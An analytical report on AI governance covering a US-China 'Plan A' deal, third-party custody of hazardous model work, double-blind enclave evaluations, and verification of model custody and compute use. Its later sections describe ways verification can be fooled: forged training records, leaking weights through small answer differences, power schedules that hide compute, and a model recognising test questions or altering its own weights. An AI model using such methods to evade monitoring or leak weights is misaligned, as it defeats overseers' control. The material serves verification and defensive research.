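The scenario describes a disagreement in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on a model that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators consider this safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a blog post that quotes this passage, argues that Plan A is only half an agreement because it details how each country could cripple the other's economy but has no procedure for deciding what is allowed. Countries usually sign agreements to reduce what they have to fight about, as they did when they set up the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. The post says the gap is probably not an accident, because any tie-breaking rule that suits one country will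 probably not suit the other.

Kokotajlo answered in the comments that his group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. He thinks openness about research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments handled each dispute as it came. The critic replied that governments would not sign without a set procedure, because they would be accepting a definite new danger, that a rival could wreck their economy, in return for protection from a vague one.

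The critic is probably right about signing, but Kokotajlo may still be right that a loose deal is better than none. Forethought's proposal shows how a project can have clear rules, but its rules are clear because one country holds most of the votes. The MIRI agreement begins with a council of two members, which presumably could not act unless both agreed. That would work for many custody decisions, because the chips or weights can stay locked until both agree. It fails when not acting is the dangerous choice, for example if one member suspects the other of cheating and the suspected member blocks the investigation.

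### Whether anyone would destroy the chips

Friedman's second objection is that vulnerable data centres could invite an attack. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because some weapons, such as those on submarines, would survive a first strike, but data centres would not. A country that expected to lose its chips would have a reason to strike first or to use the chips while it still could, and a false alarm could lead it to do either.

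Kokotajlo accepts that the situation would be frightening but argues that the choice of sites makes it less so. If China had to fire missiles at data centres outside Washington, a world war could easily follow. Seizing buildings in Mongolia would be less provocative.

Tom Davidson has nearly the opposite worry. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), he argues that countries would hesitate to destroy the chips, and that by then there would be dangerously many of them. In the scenario, the total grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year before the deal would take

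365 ÷ 5<sup>2</sup> = about 15 days in 2033

365 ÷ 5<sup>4</sup> = about 14 hours in 2040

A country that took several days to detect a violation and decide how to respond could be too late. The violator might also copy its weights elsewhere before losing its data centres.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also an argument against Plan A. The fear of retaliation that keeps a nuclear power from striking would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, since the cheat would destroy that country's chips in return. China would have an extra reason to hold back in 2040, because if each side destroyed what it could, China's computing power would fall from more than half that of the United States to a tenth. China would start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and the United States with 35 percent. Both would also have older chips in storage that the other could not reach, but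 the United States would have ten times as many.

Kokotajlo replies that destruction is supposed to cause heavy losses, so that nobody threatens it over a trade dispute. A government would accept those losses only to prevent something worse, such as a rival's bid for world domination. He concedes that a new American president might announce a path to safe superintelligence and go ahead, and that other countries might be too unsure of the danger to intervene. He would still prefer that to the present course, because the world would have gained several years to study the problem.

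Another difficulty arises when a third power catches up. If European data centres were within China's reach but not America's, the United States would have to rely on China to stop a European project. A neutral custodian with its own off switch could solve that problem, but everyone would have to trust it.

Davidson suggests, as one possible fix, letting reliable AI systems order the bombing of data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. That would remove the hesitation but make the false alarms Friedman describes much more dangerous. Davidson prefers to stop building chips and let capabilities grow slowly through better software, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable variant but still prefers more chips and slower software progress, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, while extra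 chips would let developers use safer methods that need more computation.

Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why governments should keep the chips. One proposed destroying many existing chips and the factories that make them, and estimated that a country that broke the deal would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild. The MIRI group estimates a decade or more but chose to let chips remain, because people could keep using existing models and governments would be more likely to agree. Kokotajlo thinks destruction might be as good as Plan A or better, but he warns that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be a much greater threat if nobody else had any.

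### Sharing a project without sharing its secrets

Each additional member gives spies another target, and the Urenco leak showed that one engineer at a contractor can be enough to expose secrets. Forethought lists weaker information security as a disadvantage of an international project compared with a purely American one, though it expects either to be more secure than private companies because governments would be more involved. The MIRI group also accepts that inspections might reveal sensitive information.

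The encryption that Forethought proposes would protect the weights against a single disloyal member, but not the training methods, which staff have to know to do their work. A few people who went home could take much of that knowledge with them. Letting only one contractor see the methods would reduce the risk, but the other members would then have to rely on the contractor's account of what it was building.

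Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms so that rivals and outside scientists could spot dangerous research quickly. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession to China, since the United States would lose its lead in algorithms. In return, the deal would preserve part of the American lead in chips. Friedman thinks these concessions would make the plan unacceptable in Washington, but that Beijing would see a plan that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

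Publishing methods also affects people who have not signed any agreement. Under Plan A, the weights would stay private, which Kokotajlo says would prevent terrorists from removing a model's safeguards. But a reader of the announcement pointed out that someone could apply newly published techniques to weights that are already public. Open methods therefore increase reliance on the remaining controls, especially control of chips.

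### How quickly outsiders could catch up

A custodian loses exclusive control of a model's capabilities when someone outside builds an equivalent. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trail the most capable models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. IFP estimates a lag of about eight months for Chinese and open-weight models in general. With lags of this length, a custodian that locked away the best hacking model would have roughly half a year before anyone could download one as good. That is long enough for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days like the one Amodei proposed, but not for Plan A, which is meant to last a decade.

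Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but other countries did not, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A custodian with only American allies as members would have the shorter lead, so both joint-ownership plans would need some agreement with China to stay ahead for long.

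These lags come from a period when the leaders were selling access to their models and everyone could see what worked. Kokotajlo argues that much Chinese progress depends on this. For example, Anthropic's success with coding agents was public, and other companies followed. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence services have penetrated the American companies, though he acknowledges there is little public information about this. Chinese developers can also learn from American models' answers through distillation.

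Distillation bypasses most of the protections a custodian could put on a weights file, because someone imitating the model needs only its answers. One million answers of a thousand tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes of text. If a facility let out 10 gigabytes a day, those answers would use less than half of one day's allowance, while Kimi K3's published weights file would take 156 days to transfer. A custodian could prevent distillation by refusing all outside access, but developers and customers would then lose the model's harmless uses too. Serving only a few approved users would make imitation slower and harder to hide.

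If Kokotajlo is right about how much followers depend on leaders, a model placed in custody before its first release could stay unmatched for longer than the measured lag, because outsiders would not have seen its answers or learned which methods produced it. He tentatively suggests that the best way to slow Chinese progress would be to slow American progress. Moonshot's rapid gains in hacking are some evidence against relying on this view. It is unclear how much American outputs contributed to those gains, but a developer with a strong base model can evidently improve it quickly.

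Better methods would eventually let outsiders match a locked model with few chips. The MIRI group cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in about four years. At the sixfold rate that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, the same drop would take a little over two and a half years. A developer could then build the model without breaking the MIRI agreement's limit, which is why the agreement also restricts research on AI algorithms. Plan A would slow such research through regulation but would publish whatever researchers found.

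Secret projects are a threat even if every country signs. Plan A expects 1.5 percent of chips to be missed, and these could end up in one place. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could train a model comparable to most of Anthropic's 2026 releases in about a month. Kokotajlo claims that such a cluster could not overtake the open projects for years, because they would have so many more chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, his group calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

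Plan A can therefore tolerate some copying as long as the open projects stay ahead. Staying ahead may be enough to protect against hacking, but not against help with making biological weapons, which is dangerous even from a model years behind the best.

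## When the third party does the sensitive work itself

Before a model's release, somebody has to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The test needs questions and answers that could help an attacker, and a developer may be better off not holding them. An outside expert who already has them would normally need the weights or have to send the questions to the developer's servers. A third party with custody of the task avoids both problems if it can do the hazardous work itself and return only a result. Two trials have done this for simple tests of small models. Government agencies have worked with much larger models, but the developers kept their own copies.

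### A trial with stand-ins for the secrets

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. They used a secure enclave, another name for a trusted execution environment, on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

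1. Anthropic put a model on its own server, and the institute put a set of biology questions on another. Each also supplied a mock version with the same format and invented contents.
2. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test code, and submitted it with rules about how it could use the real assets and who would see the result.
3. Both organisations reviewed the code and signed it.
4. The model and the questions travelled through encrypted channels into the enclave. It ran the approved code, sent the result to the researcher, erased what it held and shut down.

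Anthropic could read the test code but not the questions. The institute could not read the weights, although it could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

Neither asset was really secret. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, and the questions were five rows from CAMEL Biology, a public dataset. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is almost 1,900 times larger.

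*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. In OpenMined's first-hand account, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The test put just five questions to a tiny model, so it reveals little about how long a real test would take, but faster chips would not shorten the other 27 minutes, because people spent them reaching agreement.

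### A second trial with real secrets

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not protect anyone's actual confidential assets. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced a trial that did protect such assets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* reports that outsiders tested a Google DeepMind model without either side seeing the other's secrets.

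The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, tested it with prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of a safety benchmark called AILuminate. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's answers. AVERI's own staff decrypted and graded the answers.

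*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how each side could also hide parts of its code. The other side sees the code with some passages blacked out, and the software guarantees that those passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google's model relied on some proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect everything.

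A bigger weakness was that Google had several roles. According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In this trial Google ran the cloud and also owned the model, so it was the party that was not supposed to see the prompts. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation. A custodian could remove much of this conflict by running the test in another company's cloud and doing its own check of the attestation.

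### What would change at frontier scale

The second trial used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's published file is 1.56 terabytes, so storing the weights alone would take

1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5, or at least 20 chips

Running the model takes more chips than storing it, so a test that runs it would need many enclaves with encrypted links between them. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warns that the timing of traffic between chips could reveal how the model works, even if nobody can read the traffic. The parties would also have to agree on how to schedule long jobs and who pays for them.

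Experts disagree about how much work remains. Beers and Toner think that researchers have solved the fundamental problems and that the rest is engineering. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that such methods must become significantly more efficient before they are practical for frontier models. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5 percent and consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. That figure comes from Nvidia's work on the H100, and neither trial tested a cluster, so the overhead at frontier scale is still unknown. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, which may produce better evidence.

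Trask and colleagues also suggest that enclaves could make it safer to test models with advanced hacking skills. They speculate that if a model changed its own weights or the software around it, the attestation would no longer match and the machine would stop. But ordinary attestation measures software only as it loads, and Trask and colleagues warn that an administrator who can log in could alter the code after the enclave has issued its signed evidence. The enclave would therefore have to keep measuring itself during the test.

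Both trials protected secrets during a test without limiting what the developer did with its model afterwards. The developer could also refuse any test. Beers and Toner note that model owners have had this right to refuse in all of OpenMined's deployments so far, and suggest that laws could require companies to accept important research. Even under such laws, the outside body would control only the test and not the model.

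### What RUSI's access levels imply about custody

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, convened a taskforce on how outsiders can test closed models securely. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on 39 experts and received financial support from Google. It covers private evaluators but not government regulators.

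The report defines three levels of access by what an evaluator can see and do. It does not specify who keeps what, so the last three columns of the table are inferences from how such access normally works.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Who holds the weights | Who holds the test data | Who holds the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black box | Send requests and read answers | Developer | Evaluator, but the developer can read requests as they arrive | Both |
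| AL2, grey box | Also see word probabilities and some internal activity, and fine-tune the model | Developer | Evaluator, but fine-tuning data passes through the developer's systems | Both |
| AL3, white box | Read and change all the weights, and see training data and internal test results | Developer, and also the evaluator if it receives a copy | Evaluator alone, if it runs the model itself | Evaluator, which reports what the contract requires |

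None of the three levels amounts to custody of the model, because the developer always keeps a working copy. Hurel and colleagues also make the developer responsible for all the technical controls, such as enclaves, environments that block exports, and passwords that expire automatically. The developer therefore builds the system the evaluator works in and can cut off the evaluator's access.

Giving evaluators a copy of the model instead risks a leak. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and its weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. An enclave or a room that blocks exports would give evaluators deep access without this risk, as long as the controls worked.

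Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing each session to prevent theft, but this can conflict with the evaluator's need for secrecy. If the developer reviews the logs, it can read the hazardous questions the test was supposed to keep from it. A third party could review them instead, or the logs could record only the volume and timing of requests.

Results need protection as well. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation data and results as high, because this material shows what a model can do and where its defences are weak. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. The institute performs hazardous tests as a custodian might, but it does not learn how developers train the top models,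 and it has no regulatory power, so developers can ignore its findings.

### Nuclear experts and the Los Alamos copy

The case for having a third party run a test is clearest for nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and a company could not lawfully hold it. In 2024, specialists at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models could reveal dangerous nuclear information.

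In August 2025 Anthropic announced that this work had also produced a classifier that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The NNSA kept its secrets and gave Anthropic only what the company needed to build the classifier, a list of distinguishing signs in a form the agency could share. In preliminary tests, the classifier sorted conversations with 96 percent accuracy.

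The NNSA had custody of the task, and in particular of the knowledge needed to judge the model's answers, while Anthropic continued to hold, run and sell Claude. The NNSA could advise the company that a model was dangerous, but the testing arrangement did not give the agency control over the weights.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, is nearly the reverse case. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Scientists there and at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. The installation that year put the weights of a leading commercial model in a government facility.

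The installation gave the laboratory only a second copy of the weights. OpenAI kept the original and went on serving customers, so the laboratory could switch off its own copy without affecting any other. The classified work resembled custody, because government scientists could use the model on nuclear problems without sending their data to OpenAI. For the laboratory to have exclusive custody of the model, OpenAI would have had to delete every other copy, which would have ended its business with that model.

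Los Alamos shows that a government facility can host a large company's model, which several proposals for secure clusters require in practice, but a company might not let the facility hold the only copy.

### A discovery that the NSA wanted to confine

In December 2026, a dispute over cryptography raised the question of who should hold a dangerous discovery. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects US government communications, had reportedly asked them to pause.

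The New York Times first reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, citing people familiar with the matter. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency made the request weeks before the story appeared and wanted any further work confined to a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with it. Neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the story when it appeared.

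The companies responded on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods. They were adding safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

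The statement did not mention a pause. It argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), this appeared to confirm that the companies were still running such tests.

A small team of this kind would not be a custodian if it worked as the reports describe. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes teams through which the companies would do the research. Their own staff would use their own models, and coordinating with an agency would not necessarily give it a veto. The arrangement would keep knowledge within a small group, but the developer would still hold the sensitive part.

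The government did have influence. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the companies and the administration issued coordinated statements. VandeHei, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), likens the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. Regulation fits the facts better than custody does, because a regulator can press a company to stop without taking anything from it.

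Three changes would turn the team into a custodian. It would have to answer to the agency or another outside body instead of the companies. It would need the power to refuse an experiment or a publication. And the companies would have to block their other models and staff from the same research. Without the last change, the team would not have exclusive control, because the models that found the weaknesses could find them again.

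Even then, the custodian could not take back what people had already learned. The government received a copy of the findings when the companies reported them, and the researchers still remember what they discovered. A custodian that wants to hold a discovery exclusively has to be in charge before anyone makes it.

### What makes a task suitable for handing over

These cases suggest three conditions. The task's inputs and outputs must be clear enough for both sides to agree on them in advance. The custodian must be able to report the result without revealing the secret. The work should not need many rounds of experiment.

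A fixed list of hazardous questions meets all three. The custodian puts the questions to the model, grades the answers and returns a score. It should avoid returning a separate mark for each question every time the developer submits a new version. The developer could compare the marks to learn which changes improve the results, and might train the model to pass the test without making it safer.

The result can be a single word. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the companies' cryptographic discovery was new and "valid" without describing it. An outside expert can check a claimed attack this way, for instance by giving the model an encrypted message and seeing whether it returns the contents. Even a one-word result can have consequences. Caputo and colleagues report that cryptocurrencies plunged that week as investors tried to make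 sense of the warnings.

Cryptographic research as a whole meets none of the conditions. Researchers do not know beforehand what they will find, the most important result is itself a weapon, and they need to try many approaches.

The need for repetition also limits more thorough evaluations. To find out what a model can do at its worst, testers fine-tune it, give it tools and rewrite their instructions, often many times. Suppose that each change needs the 27 minutes of joint review that OpenMined's first trial took. A hundred changes would take

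100 × 27 = 2,700 minutes, or 45 hours

That is more than a working week of meetings for both organisations, and a larger model with secret code would take longer to review. The organisations could reduce this work by approving a whole family of changes at once, but they would then know less about each change.

### Handing over hazardous training steps

Training is harder to hand over than testing because its output is usually a changed model or dataset, which contains far more information than a score. The table rates four training steps against the three conditions. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has published a trial of any of these steps with an outside custodian.

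| Training step | Clear inputs and outputs? | Safe to return the result? | Few repetitions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous text from training data | Yes | Only if the developer does not have the original data | Fairly few |
| Adding a dangerous capability to a filtered model | Yes | No, but the custodian can keep the result | Perhaps a few |
| Training a model to refuse hazardous requests | Partly | Uncertain, because weights can reveal training data | Many |
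| Making a model as dangerous as possible, to test it | Partly | Yes, if the custodian returns only scores and deletes the model | Many |

Outsiders can already examine training data they do not hold. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes running tests on a private training dataset held by the AI research group EleutherAI, without revealing sensitive information. A custodian could also remove dangerous text from a developer's data, using secret knowledge to decide what to take out. But if the developer still has the original data, it can compare the two versions and list exactly the documents that an expert considers dangerous. To avoid this, the custodian would have to receive the raw data before the developer did, or keep the cleaned data and run the training itself.

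Having the custodian add a dangerous capability to a filtered model, the arrangement that the GRAM results favoured, is more promising because the custodian never has to return the resulting model to the developer. The developer would still have to trust the custodian with a copy of its filtered model, which is valuable even if it is harmless.

Refusal training has the opposite problem, since the developer needs the improved model back. If the custodian trained it on secret examples of dangerous requests, some of them might be recoverable from the weights. Hurel and colleagues cite research that partly reconstructed GPT-2's training data. The custodian could train on less specific examples, as the NNSA did when it gave Anthropic warning signs instead of weapon designs, but the model might then miss the most unusual requests. The developer would also need to check whether the training had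 damaged the model's ordinary abilities and, if so, send the model back for more training.

Deliberately making a model dangerous is the training step that an outside body could most usefully take over. OpenAI did this itself with gpt-oss, so it held the resulting version. A custodian could instead do the work inside a sealed facility, report how capable the model became, and destroy it. The custodian would need computing power, skilled staff and many attempts, and the developer would have to let it work without approving every change. This is one of the few cases where a developer could give up the dangerous model and keep its business, because nobody would lose much when that version was deleted.

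## Checking that custody is real

A developer that hands a model to a custodian makes several claims, and outsiders can check some much better than others. They can confirm with near certainty that the custodian still has a file. With more work, they can confirm that the file is the model the developer trained or sells. They can partly check whether a data centre did only the work its operator declared, and the tools for this are improving. But exclusive custody also requires that no other copy of the model exists, which nobody can prove.

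### Is the deposited file the real model?

A developer could deposit an old model, a damaged one, or a weaker version of the one it uses. The simplest safeguard is a fingerprint of the file, or hash, like the ones that identify software in attestation. A fingerprint can be 32 bytes long however big the file is, and it does not reveal the contents. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. So if the developer publishes a fingerprint when training ends, and the custodian later computes the same one from the deposited file, the file has not changed.

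In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call such a fingerprint a cryptographic commitment, because the developer cannot substitute other data afterwards. But a developer could publish the fingerprint of a decoy and then deposit the decoy, and the two would match. Someone therefore has to link the deposited file to the model that customers use or to the training run that produced it.

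To check whether the model in custody is the deployed one, the custodian can put the same questions to both and compare the answers. Two runs of the same model can differ slightly, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) explain that many systems already give identical answers if the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together stay the same. The developer would have to record those settings, along with the random numbers the model used to choose its words.

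This comparison cannot detect a better model that the developer keeps for its own use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that a dishonest company might recognise the test questions and treat them differently. A custodian could avoid this by choosing from questions customers have already asked, if the developer gave the custodian fingerprints of the answers at the time.

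The custodian can also check whether the file came from the training run it is supposed to have come from. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during a run. The developer would hand over a fingerprint of each checkpoint as the run went on. Afterwards a verifier would pick a few intervals at random, load the weights from the start of each, repeat the training on the same data, and see whether the result roughly matched the next checkpoint.

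Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 50 of them. If the developer invented 5 percent of the record, the chance of hitting at least one invented interval is

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> = about 92 percent

Repeating 50 intervals takes 0.5 percent of the original computation. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a verifier with 1,000 chips would need about two weeks, at the rate assumed earlier of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second per chip.

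Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might construct a record that passes this test without having done the training. Further tests catch some of these forgeries, but Baker and colleagues list finding better tests as an open research problem. Cryptographers have also tried zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, cite a finding that a "hollow" model can pass such proofs with little effort. Even a genuine training record only shows how the developer made the deposited file, so it can't rule out that the developer went on training a second copy.

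### Does the custodian still have it?

A custodian might lose the file in a disk failure, or delete it to save money, and nobody would notice until someone needed it. Retrieving the whole file to check would be slow and create another copy. Asking for the fingerprint wouldn't prove that the custodian still has the file, because it could delete the file, keep the fingerprint and repeat it on request.

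The cryptographers Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski introduced a better method in 2007, called a proof of retrievability. A common version has four steps:

1. The developer encrypts the file, adds some redundant data, and cuts the result into blocks.
2. It attaches a short tag to each block, computed with a secret key, and gives that key to whoever will do the checking.
3. From time to time the checker names some blocks at random, and the custodian sends them back with their tags.
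4. The checker uses the key to confirm that each tag fits its block.

A custodian that has lost a block cannot make up a replacement with a valid tag. Suppose that 1 percent of the blocks are missing. Each random check has a 99 percent chance of landing on an intact block, so the chance that 460 checks find at least one gap is

1 − 0.99<sup>460</sup> = about 99 percent

The number of checks does not depend on the file's size. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would make 1.56 million one-megabyte blocks, and checking 460 of them would cover 0.03 percent of the file.

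Random checks are poor at finding very small losses. If only 156 of those blocks were missing, 460 checks would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding a missing one. The developer can make up for this by adding enough redundant data to rebuild the file when up to 1 percent is missing. Any loss the checks are likely to overlook would then be small enough to repair.

The file is useless without its decryption key, so the key needs to be tested separately. If several people each hold a share of the key, they could rehearse by decrypting a small dummy file encrypted with the same key.

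These checks cannot show whether other copies exist. A correct answer shows that whoever sent it can read the requested blocks, and a custodian with a hundred copies would give the same answer as a custodian with one. The custodian might even fetch the blocks from a commercial cloud service each time. A strict time limit would make that harder but would not stop the custodian from keeping a second copy. The checks also cannot show whether the developer kept a copy, because the developer takes no part in them.

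### Is there another copy?

Supervising a developer as it deletes its copy of a model does not tell a verifier whether other copies exist. If an employee had copied the file to a disk the day before and put it in a drawer, the deletion would go the same way, since it never involves that disk. Better cryptography cannot change this, because a proof can only cover machines that take part in it.

A verifier can prove that a particular machine no longer holds the model weights. It fills the machine's entire storage with new random data and then asks for the data back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine that returns all of it has no room left for anything else. The verifier has to know the machine's true capacity, and the test cannot detect copies on machines the verifier doesn't know about.

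The remaining evidence is indirect. Records can show who had permission to read the weights, when backups ran, and how much data crossed the network. They are useful for finding a forgotten backup, but the developer writes them and could alter them. If an outsider receives cryptographic fingerprints of the records every day, the developer cannot change the records later without being detected, though it can still omit events when it first writes them.

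Employees may know things that the records omit. Baker and colleagues propose formal whistleblower programmes in which staff can confidentially read what their employer has told the verifier. Staff would also meet the verifier regularly in person, so that the employer could not easily silence them. Rewards and anonymous reporting would encourage people to come forward. Interviews could also expose staff who try to hide something but give inconsistent accounts.

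These methods work much better against secret training than against secret copying, because training a frontier model takes hundreds of people, while one person with access can copy it. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini name 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively. If 500 people knew of a violation, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be over 99 percent. If only three people knew, the chance would be about 3 percent. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that staff-based checks can reliably catch small-scale use of a frontier model. They also expect AI to reduce the number of people needed for development.

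Controlling chips is a further safeguard, because anyone with a hidden copy of the weights would need unmonitored chips to run it. This limits how widely they could use the copy, but it would not prevent a few dangerous uses, especially of a smaller model.

It would be better if the developer had never had an uncontrolled copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring the data centre closely. They propose this for monitoring deployed models, but the same approach would help a custodian that also ran the training. The custodian would then need to show only that nothing as large as the model had left the building, which instruments can measure.

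Even this claim has a gap, because a checker that repeats a model's answers usually has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest operator could hide data in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a data centre with 200,000 chips answering requests at full speed could, in the worst case, leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Making answers exactly repeatable would close most of the gap. But if a developer has already trained a model in its own building, the claim that no copy remains there rests on the developer's word and its fear of exposure.

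### Did the declared chips do only declared work?

A developer that gave up one model could train another on the chips it kept, so custody also depends on knowing what those chips do. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts, consider how to check work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They divide the problem into four subgoals:

- The declared training and the declared outputs happened as the operator described.
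- The declared models, data and code comply with the rules.
- Known data centres did no large-scale work beyond what their operators declared.
- No hidden data centre is large enough for a violation.

Someone who wants to cheat will choose whichever subgoal is easiest to get around. If a verifier had a 90 percent chance of catching a violation of each of three subgoals and a 30 percent chance for the fourth, its chance of catching a careful cheat would be about 30 percent.

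Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a family of methods that could cover all four subgoals by itself, so if one failed, the others would still work.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the programs, data and models they used | Flaws are hard to repair, and rivals may distrust the maker | Basic versions on sale; robust ones need research |
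| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips | Needs research |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted chips repeat samples of the declared work | Measurements are imprecise | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
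| Interviews | Verifiers question staff about an agreed list of subjects | People may lie successfully | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence through agents and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues think determined states could probably get around the three technical layers until research advances. Chips are a particular worry because their makers cannot repair most hardware flaws after production. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. Ansari likewise thinks trusted execution environments need more development before regulators can rely on them to check what a chip is running.

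Harack and colleagues, led from Oxford University, are more optimistic about timing. They judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computing is not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Devices separate from the AI chips might take several months to design, build and install, while new features inside the chips would take several years to reach enough data centres.

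Scher and Thiergart's review, from November 2024, found that most of the mechanisms it covered needed years of research, but that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Its main practical point is that physical access can often replace missing technology. One idea it favours is limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips would have fast links within the group and slow links to everything else. The slow links could send out text but couldn't exchange updates fast enough for a large training run. Inspectors can check cables much more easily than software. A single group could still train something, but at the useful speed assumed earlier it would need more than seven months to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

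### Measuring power from outside

In 2026, researchers began testing whether physical sensors can do what these reviews suggested they might. Every operation uses energy, so the reading from a meter on the power cable should give an upper bound on how much work a chip could have done. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss.

The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the chip's settings and with the numbers it is processing, and the operator controls both. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, and each can use anything from 1 to 1.5 joules. The verifier has to accept any reading up to 150 joules. If the operator does the declared work for 100 joules, it has 50 to spare, and if hidden work uses half a joule per unit, it can do

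(1.5 − 1) × 100 ÷ 0.5 = 100 hidden units

without exceeding the limit. Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a similar result. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of everything the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a less precise format that runs faster. That is a theoretical ceiling, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy did hide at least 41 percent.

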